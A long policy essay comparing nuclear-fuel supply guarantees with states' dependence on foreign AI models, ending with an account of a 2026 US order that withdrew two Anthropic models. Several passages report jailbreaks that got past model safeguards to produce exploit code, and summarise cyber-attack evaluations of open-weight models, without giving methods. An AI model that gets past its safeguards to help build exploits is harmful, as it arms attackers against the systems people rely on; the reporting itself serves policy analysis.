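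Other countries stopped buying from their alternative supplier. Finland's Loviisa plant used Westinghouse fuel for the smaller type of reactor in the 2000s, then went back to buying only from Russia, and Westinghouse stopped making that fuel. Loviisa did not load Westinghouse fuel again until 2024. The Czech plant at Temelín started up with Westinghouse fuel, had trouble with bent fuel assemblies, switched to Russian fuel in 2010 and signed a new contract with Westinghouse in 2022. A second supplier needs regular orders to stay in business, so a customer has to pay to keep one even in years when it seems unnecessary.

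Ukraine has replaced a hostile supplier of fuel assemblies with a friendly one, Westinghouse. That is a large improvement for a country at war, but Ukraine has not really diversified, and its single supplier could still fail or change its terms.

### How quickly a customer can change its AI

An AI customer can sometimes switch suppliers in an afternoon, because many companies' APIs accept requests in a similar format and marketplaces such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through one account. According to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the American maker of the coding tool Cursor built one of its own models on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. Evidently, many customers will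 change suppliers for a lower price.

Switching takes longer when a model is part of a larger system. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warns that it can take months. Two models may respond differently to the same instructions, so a ministry has to test the new one on its own cases and repeat any extra training it gave the old one. The committees want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress the difficulty. But even a year would be short compared with the time needed to change reactor fuel suppliers.

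Switching cloud providers is also getting easier, at least in Europe. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits the customer's notice period to two months and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move. If that isn't technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months.

Using a second cloud provider doesn't help, however, if the developer has to withdraw the model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the US government restricted two American models in June 2026, customers lost them on all the major cloud platforms at once. The order applied to the developer, so it didn't matter whose servers customers used.

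### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a stored copy also protects a state against a US decision to cut off access. The state needs its own copy because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, a government can shut down a hosting service as easily as an API.

These open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in cyber skills. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

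The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

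The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so success there does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-guarded one. A state that fell back on Kimi K3 in July would have been much worse at finding serious flaws in its own systems before attackers did. But the tests covered only cyber skills, so they provide little evidence of how well the model could check tax returns.

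Within two months, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, offered a better fallback. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete exploits on its own, like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, so every state that gains this fallback also faces attackers who can use it.

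The next version may arrive late or not at all. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on safety and security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

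### The debate in Washington

The US government has considered restricting Chinese models for more than a year. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, an export blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Z.ai is already on the list, but its model weights can still be downloaded.

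The release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of banning Chinese AI models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that a ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials considering milder measures, such as security warnings and limits on government purchases. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

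American companies disagreed about what the government should do about open models. A group of 179 founders and technology companies asked it to preserve access to open models from anywhere. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that same week.

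Congress has concentrated on government use of Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill that would bar federal agencies from buying these models or software that relies on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department and also cover models derived from Chinese ones. Neither had become law by mid-October.

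According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials were discussing a rule in November that would make companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. They had not restricted the models or punished their developers, so private companies in the United States can still use them.

Other states have to consider what Washington might ask them to give up. The UAE had to cut its AI ties with China to get American chips, and Washington could ask another customer to stop using Chinese models on the same grounds. It has more opportunities to do so as licensing requirements expand. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand now also face additional licensing requirements. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state's American service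 and its Chinese fallback could then both depend on decisions by the same government.

### Three suppliers under one government

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether suppliers can be cut off together. Suppose a state buys AI services from three suppliers, and each has a 5 percent chance of being cut off in a given year. If the three risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent. Now suppose one government can stop all three with a single order, and there is a 4 percent chance each year that it will. The chance of losing all three is then at least 4 percent, which is at least 320 times as high.

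| Illustrative arrangement | Yearly chance of losing every supplier | Average time between such losses |
|---|---|---|
| Three suppliers with independent risks of 5 percent | 0.0125 percent | 8,000 years |
| Three suppliers that one government can stop together | At least 4 percent | 25 years or less |
| Two suppliers under different governments, with independent risks of 5 percent | 0.25 percent | 400 years |

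In this example, two suppliers under different governments are much safer than three under the same one. Adding a fourth or fifth supplier to the second row would barely help, because one order from that government would stop them all. A state should therefore first count how many governments can cut it off, and only then how many companies supply it.

The last row is still too optimistic if one crisis could lead both governments to act. A war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could disrupt American and Chinese suppliers at the same time. Uranium buyers have a similar problem. Urenco and Orano are separate companies, but their home governments are close allies, so a country under Western sanctions could lose both at once and have only Russia and China left.

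### What a choice of sellers leaves unresolved

Diversification works well against being cut off if the suppliers answer to different governments and the customer keeps a second one ready. It works less well against the conditions suppliers impose. A customer can reject one seller's terms and go to another, but this fails when the sellers set the same terms. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, have agreed on what to require of anyone who buys enrichment technology. A powerful supplier can also require the customer to give up the alternative supplier, as the UAE found.

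Customers learn something by switching suppliers. Ukraine's state nuclear company, Energoatom, learned to qualify a new fuel and now makes some parts of the fuel assemblies under licence from Westinghouse, but it did not learn to enrich uranium. Similarly, a ministry that compares several AI models will get better at judging them but will not learn to train a frontier model.

Having several suppliers does little to address the complaint about lower standing. Competing suppliers may treat a customer with more respect, and that may be enough for a government that mainly wants reliable electricity or software. But a government that objects to a world divided into producers and customers would still be a customer, however many suppliers it had.

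## How promises of nuclear fuel have held up

Supporters of guaranteed access and of sovereign capability disagree first about whether a customer can trust a promise of supply. Nuclear fuel provides the longest record of such promises. Suppliers have delivered most of the fuel they contracted to deliver, but two American decisions in the 1970s changed the terms after customers had planned their reactors around them.

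### The United States stops taking orders

In 1974 the United States was the only country that exported uranium enrichment services on a large scale. Its Atomic Energy Commission ran three plants, and customers had to sign contracts eight years before the first delivery. The commission set a deadline of 30 June 1974 for reactors that would need their first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the commission's Brussels staff expected Western European requests for seven reactors at the end of May but had requests for 33 a month later.

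By then the commission had contracts to fuel reactors with a total capacity of 273,000 megawatts and requests for another 91,000. Its plants could support about 320,000, so demand exceeded capacity by 44,000 megawatts. It stopped signing contracts in June but made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel.

The commission had always served customers in the order they applied. According to GAO, it did so partly because picking favourites would weaken American assurances of dependability. That rule would have given Japan 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of its 33. The commission nevertheless moved six contracts from Japan to France, Germany, Spain and Puerto Rico. On 6 August it offered firm contracts for all 15 American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 foreign requests got conditional contracts, which would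 take effect only if regulators approved the reuse of plutonium as reactor fuel. The commission then ended long-term contracting and said private companies would meet later demand, although no company had committed to building a plant.

In the American account, the United States broke no promises. The contracts for 99 foreign reactors remained in force, the commission's rules forbade it to sell more than it could produce, and Nixon announced that the United States would fill the conditional contracts in any event. A customer could reply that its government's agreement with Washington promised "equitable access", which American officials had always said meant first come, first served. Nixon's assurance also depended on plants that had not been built, and he resigned three days after giving it. The halt looks more like bad planning than bad faith, but either is a risk for a power company that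 needs fuel for decades.

In late 1974 the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* warned that a "contracting gap" was pushing foreign customers towards other suppliers or enrichment programmes of their own. It also explained that Washington wanted to keep those customers because their "dependence on us for periodic refueling" helped to enforce their promises not to build weapons. This makes it hard for a supplier to give a convincing assurance, because it has no leverage if the fuel will arrive whatever the customer does.

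Two European consortia, EURODIF and Urenco, were already planning enrichment plants before the halt. GAO notes this as one reason European power companies had shown little interest in American contracts that spring. The halt more plausibly influenced Brazil, which turned to West Germany for enrichment technology the following year. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law article, concludes that the United States might have lost its monopoly anyway, but that its policies hastened the loss.

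### Fuel for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay, for 30 years, and India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there. Inspectors would check the fuel, but the agreement did not give them access to India's other nuclear sites.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. At U.S. Senate (1980) hearings on the fuel exports, Senator John Glenn said that four years before the test the United States had sent India a note ruling out the use of American materials in nuclear explosives, and that India had ignored it. India called the test peaceful and said that everything in the device was Indian.

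Congress responded with the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which forbade nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA inspected all of that state's peaceful nuclear activities. The rule applied to export applications filed more than 18 months after the act became law, and to shipments that would begin after 24 months, even under existing agreements. The president could override the rule for a particular export, but Congress could then block the shipment.

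Deliveries to Tarapur were already late when the act passed. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told parliament in March 1978 that the trouble had arisen from India's test, although this did not justify the delay. In the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978), a member asked whether India could buy elsewhere in the meantime. Desai answered that it could not until the Americans said they were unable to supply. A supplier could therefore leave India short of fuel and still bound to the agreement by delaying without refusing. Desai said he could have had plenty of fuel by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but added, "Even if Tarapur has to close, I am not going to do it."

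When Desai visited Washington later that year, President Carter promised to make every effort "consistent with American law" to maintain supplies, according to ThePrint. In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two shipments because it thought the grace period had ended. Carter disagreed and authorised them the next month. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he argued that a refusal would let India say the United States had broken the agreement, and so consider itself free to reprocess the used fuel.

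India maintained that if fuel deliveries to Tarapur stopped, it could do as it liked with the used fuel, which contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, so the supplier also had reason to fear a cut-off. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified at the Senate hearings, thought "blackmail" was not too strong a word for India's position.

Congress could block the sale of nuclear fuel to India only if both houses objected. The House objected by 298 votes to 98, but the Senate let the shipments go ahead by 48 to 46, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Even so, only one of the two shipments arrived.

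In April 1981 American officials told an Indian delegation that US law left no hope of further fuel and suggested an "amicable termination" of the 1963 fuel supply agreement, according to the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). India wanted to keep the agreement. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as supplier on the same terms. France accepted India's wish to reprocess the used fuel but then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, which India rejected, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). France and India announced a deal that November.

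### Who broke faith over Tarapur

India argued that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963. The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that the agreement had the force of a treaty. An Indian newspaper editorial, reprinted in the Girilal Jain Archive's *Breach of an agreement*, went further than the government, arguing that the United States had in effect abrogated the deal in 1978 by making future fuel depend on inspections that India had never accepted.

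Many in Congress thought India had broken faith first by using assistance meant for peaceful purposes to make an explosive. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) later made the legal argument that India broke the Tarapur agreement itself by claiming that after 1993 it could use the plutonium in Tarapur's fuel for anything, including weapons. On this view, the United States could suspend deliveries until India gave assurances.

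India has the better case on the fuel agreement. Its test did not use Tarapur's fuel, and American officials cited their own law, not a breach at the plant, as the reason for stopping deliveries. The American case is stronger on the wider relationship, since the United States had good reason to stop trusting India with nuclear materials. Other customers were troubled that Congress had changed the conditions for everyone, including states that had not conducted a nuclear test.

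The pressure also failed to open India's other sites to inspection. *U.S.-India safeguards dispute* counts 15 major Indian nuclear facilities in operation or under construction, 12 of them outside IAEA inspection. The United States had supplied only Tarapur, so withholding fuel from that plant gave it little influence over the rest. In 2006, although India had still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Congress allowed the president to waive several legal requirements for nuclear cooperation with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The two governments agreed on the text of a new cooperation agreement the next year.

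### From study groups to stockpiles

The 1978 act was also meant to make supply more reliable. It required the president to propose an interim stockpile with enough fuel to run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for 100 years, and to negotiate an international nuclear fuel authority, which was never created. To benefit, a non-nuclear-weapon state would have had to accept full inspection, build no new enrichment or reprocessing plant, and put any existing one under international control.

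Carter had meanwhile launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which more than 500 experts from 46 countries studied ways to make civil nuclear power less useful for weapons. It ran from 1977 to 1980 and produced no binding supply arrangement. The IAEA then set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, which failed to reach consensus and suspended its work in 1987.

The idea returned under Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA from 1997 to 2009. The expert group that he commissioned set out five approaches in its 2005 report:

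1. Strengthen the existing market, for example through long-term contracts backed by governments.
2. Add international supply guarantees, with the IAEA as a participant.
3. Persuade owners to put existing plants under multinational control.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership, especially regional ones.
5. If nuclear power expanded greatly, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements.

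The first two would not change who owns the plants, while the others would give customers a share in running them. Governments made the most progress with the second approach, building two reserves of low-enriched uranium, one owned by Russia and the other by the IAEA.

| | Russian reserve, Angarsk | IAEA bank, Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Cost | Uranium worth about $250 million in 2010, plus upkeep | $150 million pledged for setting up and running the bank until 2036 |
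| Who pays | Russia | The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the UAE, Norway and Kazakhstan |
| IAEA board approval | 27 November 2009 | 3 December 2010 |
| Opened | December 2010 | 10 December 2019 |
| Withdrawals | None publicly known | None, according to the operator |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered $50 million for the IAEA fuel bank in 2006. According to NTI, the offer required governments to add $100 million and the IAEA to approve the project. Kuwait and the UAE gave $10 million each and Norway gave $5 million, according to AsiaNews (2015). The bank became a working reserve 13 years after the offer, which is longer than most customers could wait in a crisis.

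### How a state would get the fuel

To draw on the Angarsk reserve, a state that has lost its supply applies to the IAEA, which passes the request to Russia, and Russia delivers the uranium. NTI says any non-nuclear-weapon state in the IAEA can apply if it is meeting its non-proliferation obligations. The state pays the market price, and the money goes towards refilling the reserve. According to the IAEA, the reserve covers only disruptions unrelated to technical or commercial problems.

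The Arms Control Association (2015) lists stricter written conditions for the IAEA bank. A power plant's supply must have failed, and the state must be unable to replace it on the market, from another government or by any other means. The state must have, and be complying with, an agreement that puts all its nuclear material under safeguards. It must also sign a supply contract and pay the full cost of replacing the uranium before it receives any. According to the IAEA, the agency's director general decides whether a request qualifies and keeps the board informed. This partly solves the Tarapur problem, because no national legislature votes on each request.

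The bank would supply the state with uranium hexafluoride, which a fabricator still has to turn into fuel assemblies for its type of reactor. This would not solve the problem of a state that had fallen out with the only company making those assemblies. Ukraine's long search for a second fuel design shows how serious that problem can be.

The reserves are also small. World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* reports that Angarsk holds enough enriched uranium for two full reactor cores. Together, the two reserves contain less than half as much enriched uranium as the United States allowed in from Russia under its waivers for 2024.

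Neither reserve would have helped in the cases that damaged trust most. The 1974 halt affected orders for future reactors and resulted from a shortage of capacity, a commercial and technical problem. India would not have qualified for the IAEA bank because most of its facilities were outside safeguards. The reserves suit a state that obeys the rules, already has a reactor and suddenly loses every supplier for political reasons, but such cases are very rare.

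The reserves have gone unused, but this is weak evidence that they failed, because a reserve can be useful even if no one ever draws on it. A commentator quoted by World Nuclear News thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever use the Angarsk reserve, but suggested that it might reassure countries with no supply of their own. To judge whether it does, we would need to know whether any of those countries planned differently because of it.

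### Why many developing states objected

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement criticised the extra conditions attached to fuel banks. Some governments suspected that the proposals served the commercial or strategic interests of the nuclear-weapon states. Others thought a bank would confirm their dependence on a few suppliers, or feared that they would lose access to enrichment and reprocessing technology if they accepted its fuel.

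They had reason for that last fear. The 1978 act had reserved fuel assurances for states that built no new enrichment plants. ElBaradei had called for a moratorium on new national plants, though he also said that no state should have to give up its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The objectors largely won this argument. The IAEA says its bank does not affect members' right to develop their own fuel-cycle facilities, and countries that use the Angarsk reserve do not have to give up that right either. This concession made the reserves acceptable to more governments. But many supporters had wanted countries to forgo enrichment in exchange for access to the reserves, and countries can now have both.

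The worry about dependence remains. Russia controls the uranium at Angarsk and has since restricted enriched uranium exports to the United States. The IAEA owns the uranium in Kazakhstan, which is better for a customer that distrusts the big suppliers, but the agency still has to judge the customer's conduct. A government that expects a dispute with the agency's inspectors cannot count on the bank when it would most need the fuel.

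### Did an assurance change anyone's plans?

There is no well-documented case of a state dropping an enrichment plant because someone had guaranteed its fuel. Most states with nuclear power import enrichment, but most of them have too few reactors to justify a plant, and many never planned one. Even if nine out of ten such states built no plant after receiving an assurance, the assurance might have made no difference, because the same share of similar states without one might not have built a plant either.

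The UAE, often cited as a model of restraint, gave up enrichment in 2009, before either reserve opened, and had no enrichment programme to close. Its donation to the IAEA bank shows that it supported the idea, but not that the bank changed Emirati plans.

South Korea comes closer to a real test of fuel guarantees. In the 1970s it dropped a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, but it did so under heavy pressure from the United States, its military protector. The case is better evidence for the power of an ally's threats than for that of a fuel guarantee, and it concerned reprocessing rather than enrichment. South Korea has also continued to seek American consent to enrich uranium.

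Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* examines American diplomacy toward South Korea, Brazil, Pakistan and Iran in the 1970s. That diplomacy had mixed results, partly because Washington often put other interests first. Cleary concludes that underlying trends influenced the four governments' decisions about making fuel more than the diplomacy did. Brazil, Pakistan and Iran all later enriched uranium, Iran after turning down several offers of foreign fuel.

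Better evidence would come from states that had serious plans for a plant before they received an assurance, as shown by a budget, a chosen site or orders for centrifuge parts. If such a state then cancelled the plant, and its internal papers recorded the assurance as the reason, that would be strong evidence. A public statement would be weaker, because a government that dropped a plant for lack of money may prefer to credit a diplomatic success.

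If assurances matter, more states should have sought enrichment after trust in them fell in 1974 and 1978. Some did, but the oil crisis had also led many governments to expand nuclear power and look for new fuel sources, and India's test gave its neighbours a military reason to seek enrichment. A useful comparison would be between states that had relied on American fuel and states that had not, but had similar energy needs and security threats.

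Suppliers could test a government's motives more directly by offering to let it store ten years of fuel on its own soil. A large reactor uses 27 tonnes a year, so this would take 270 tonnes, more than both reserves hold. The uranium would cost roughly $560 million at the 2010 value of the Angarsk stock, before fabrication. A state that mainly feared a cut-off should find the offer attractive, since it would have a decade to find another supplier. A state that still insisted on an enrichment plant would probably want something that no fuel guarantee can provide.

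## The June 2026 withdrawal of two American AI models

AI suppliers have a much shorter record than nuclear fuel suppliers, and one event dominates it. In June 2026 a US government order led the American company Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for every customer. Most users regained access after 19 days. Governments that depend on American AI have since disagreed about whether the cut-off or the return of access matters more.

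### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the general public, with smaller AI systems called classifiers blocking requests that might help an attacker.

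The episode began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Christakis, cites reports that officials first asked the company to withdraw the model voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners, but Anthropic did not agree.

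At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

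On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad.

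### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company objected that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

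Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from foreigners. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's account.

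The company was also in a wider dispute with the administration. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Even if those observers were wrong, foreign customers have reason to worry that they could lose a service because of a dispute between an American company and the US government.

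### How export law reached a running service

Export controls usually apply to goods, files or technical knowledge that a foreigner receives, but an API user receives only a model's answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) therefore describes the department's claim of authority over access as novel. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

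The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the second concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner in every country.

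Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the strength of the government's case depends on what it was controlling. Model weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users. The government could also try to control dangerous answers, since the law counts information needed to develop or use a controlled item as technology. To justify a ban on all foreign access, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

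Christakis doubts that the government meant to single out foreigners. Export law gave it no clear way to stop an American from using an American model at home, and its other emergency powers were slower or a poor fit. The government probably used a nationality rule because export law was the only legal tool available at short notice. The rule worked badly as a security measure, because it covered a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American criminal.

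An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The end of the controls made an early ruling less likely, so the department may be able to use its argument for the order again.

### Two earlier warnings

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips with few restrictions, countries under arms embargoes could get almost none, and all other countries faced national quotas. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls the quotas unprecedented. The rule was also the first to control model weights, and it covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Several allies in the middle tier objected. The Trump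 administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

The Diffusion Rule treated allies better than the June 2026 order did in one respect. Its criteria and list of countries were public, so a government could see where it stood and plan accordingly. The June order did not distinguish Britain from any other foreign country.

The other warning involved the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and had never stopped serving the court itself. Even in Microsoft's version, a foreign official had lost an ordinary office service because of American sanctions.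 The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative.

### Allies ask for access and for alternatives

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the US government's recognition that the strongest models could be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked the United States to share access and promised more money for French AI in case it did not. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

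India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said democratic nations should have access to such models to protect their critical systems. His remarks, published on his office's website, PMIndia, did not mention the American order. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

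Speakers in the British House of Lords drew different conclusions from the withdrawal. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record for 16 June, records one peer defending the Americans, who had acted on a security flaw and had lost the models too. Another, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said the institute could lead the training of a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions. A third wanted Britain's AI Security Institute to have legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in the UK, a power similar to the one whose use had just alarmed Britain's allies.

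The minister replied that sovereignty meant having leverage over key parts of the supply chain, such as AI hardware, as well as controlling models. Britain could bargain with that leverage, but it would take years to build. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* reports a similar concern about dependence on foreign frontier models.

Singapore's government reacted more calmly. In a parliamentary answer on 7 July, its digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) said that frontier models helped with advanced research and cybersecurity but made up a small share of demand, and that most users already had models that were good enough. The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and planned to work with several providers. This is probably the most practical response for a small state that doesn't expect to change American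 policy.

Several analysts outside government expected China to benefit. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries which fear losing American AI will turn to Chinese models. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, thinks the damage to America's reputation as a reliable supplier will be hard to undo. The Peterson Institute for International Economics published an analysis whose title warned that ad hoc controls "could help China". But analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a state that switched to Chinese models would then be exposed to Beijing's decisions.

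### What governments changed

Most of the spending that governments announced around the time of the order had other causes. In the Lords, the minister cited £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, made up of a £500 million fund and a £1.1 billion hardware plan. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, had described the fund to Parliament on 8 June, four days before the order, and the minister referred to the hardware plan as already announced. The European Commission's plans to support European AI also came before the cut-off.

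Macron's funding pledge and Singapore's plan to diversify followed the order, but both were statements of intent, so they are weak evidence that the cut-off changed a budget or a contract. Six months is also a short time for such changes to appear, since governments usually set budgets once a year and public contracts can run for several years.

Allies also sought guarantees. Macron expected progress within weeks on the G7's "trusted partners" scheme. But the US government had still not published a framework by October, so any ally with early access relied on permission with no public rule to check it against.

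The best-documented changes were in the United States. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notify officials of serious jailbreaks and set aside compute for government testing. At officials' request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request.

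These changes went well beyond the rules in force when the crisis began. According to Compliance Week, Trump's executive order of 2 June had proposed voluntary access of up to 30 days before release and authorised no mandatory licences. Foreign customers may benefit from more testing, because holding a model back before release does less harm than withdrawing it after a hospital has come to rely on it. But American officials still decide when a model is ready, and foreign governments have no say.

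### Whether the quick recovery should reassure customers

The June withdrawal showed that access can be revoked, but it is little evidence of how often cut-offs will happen or how long they will last. An optimist could reply that the controls lasted only 18 days and that pressure to lift them came from several directions. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement to protect confidence in American AI.

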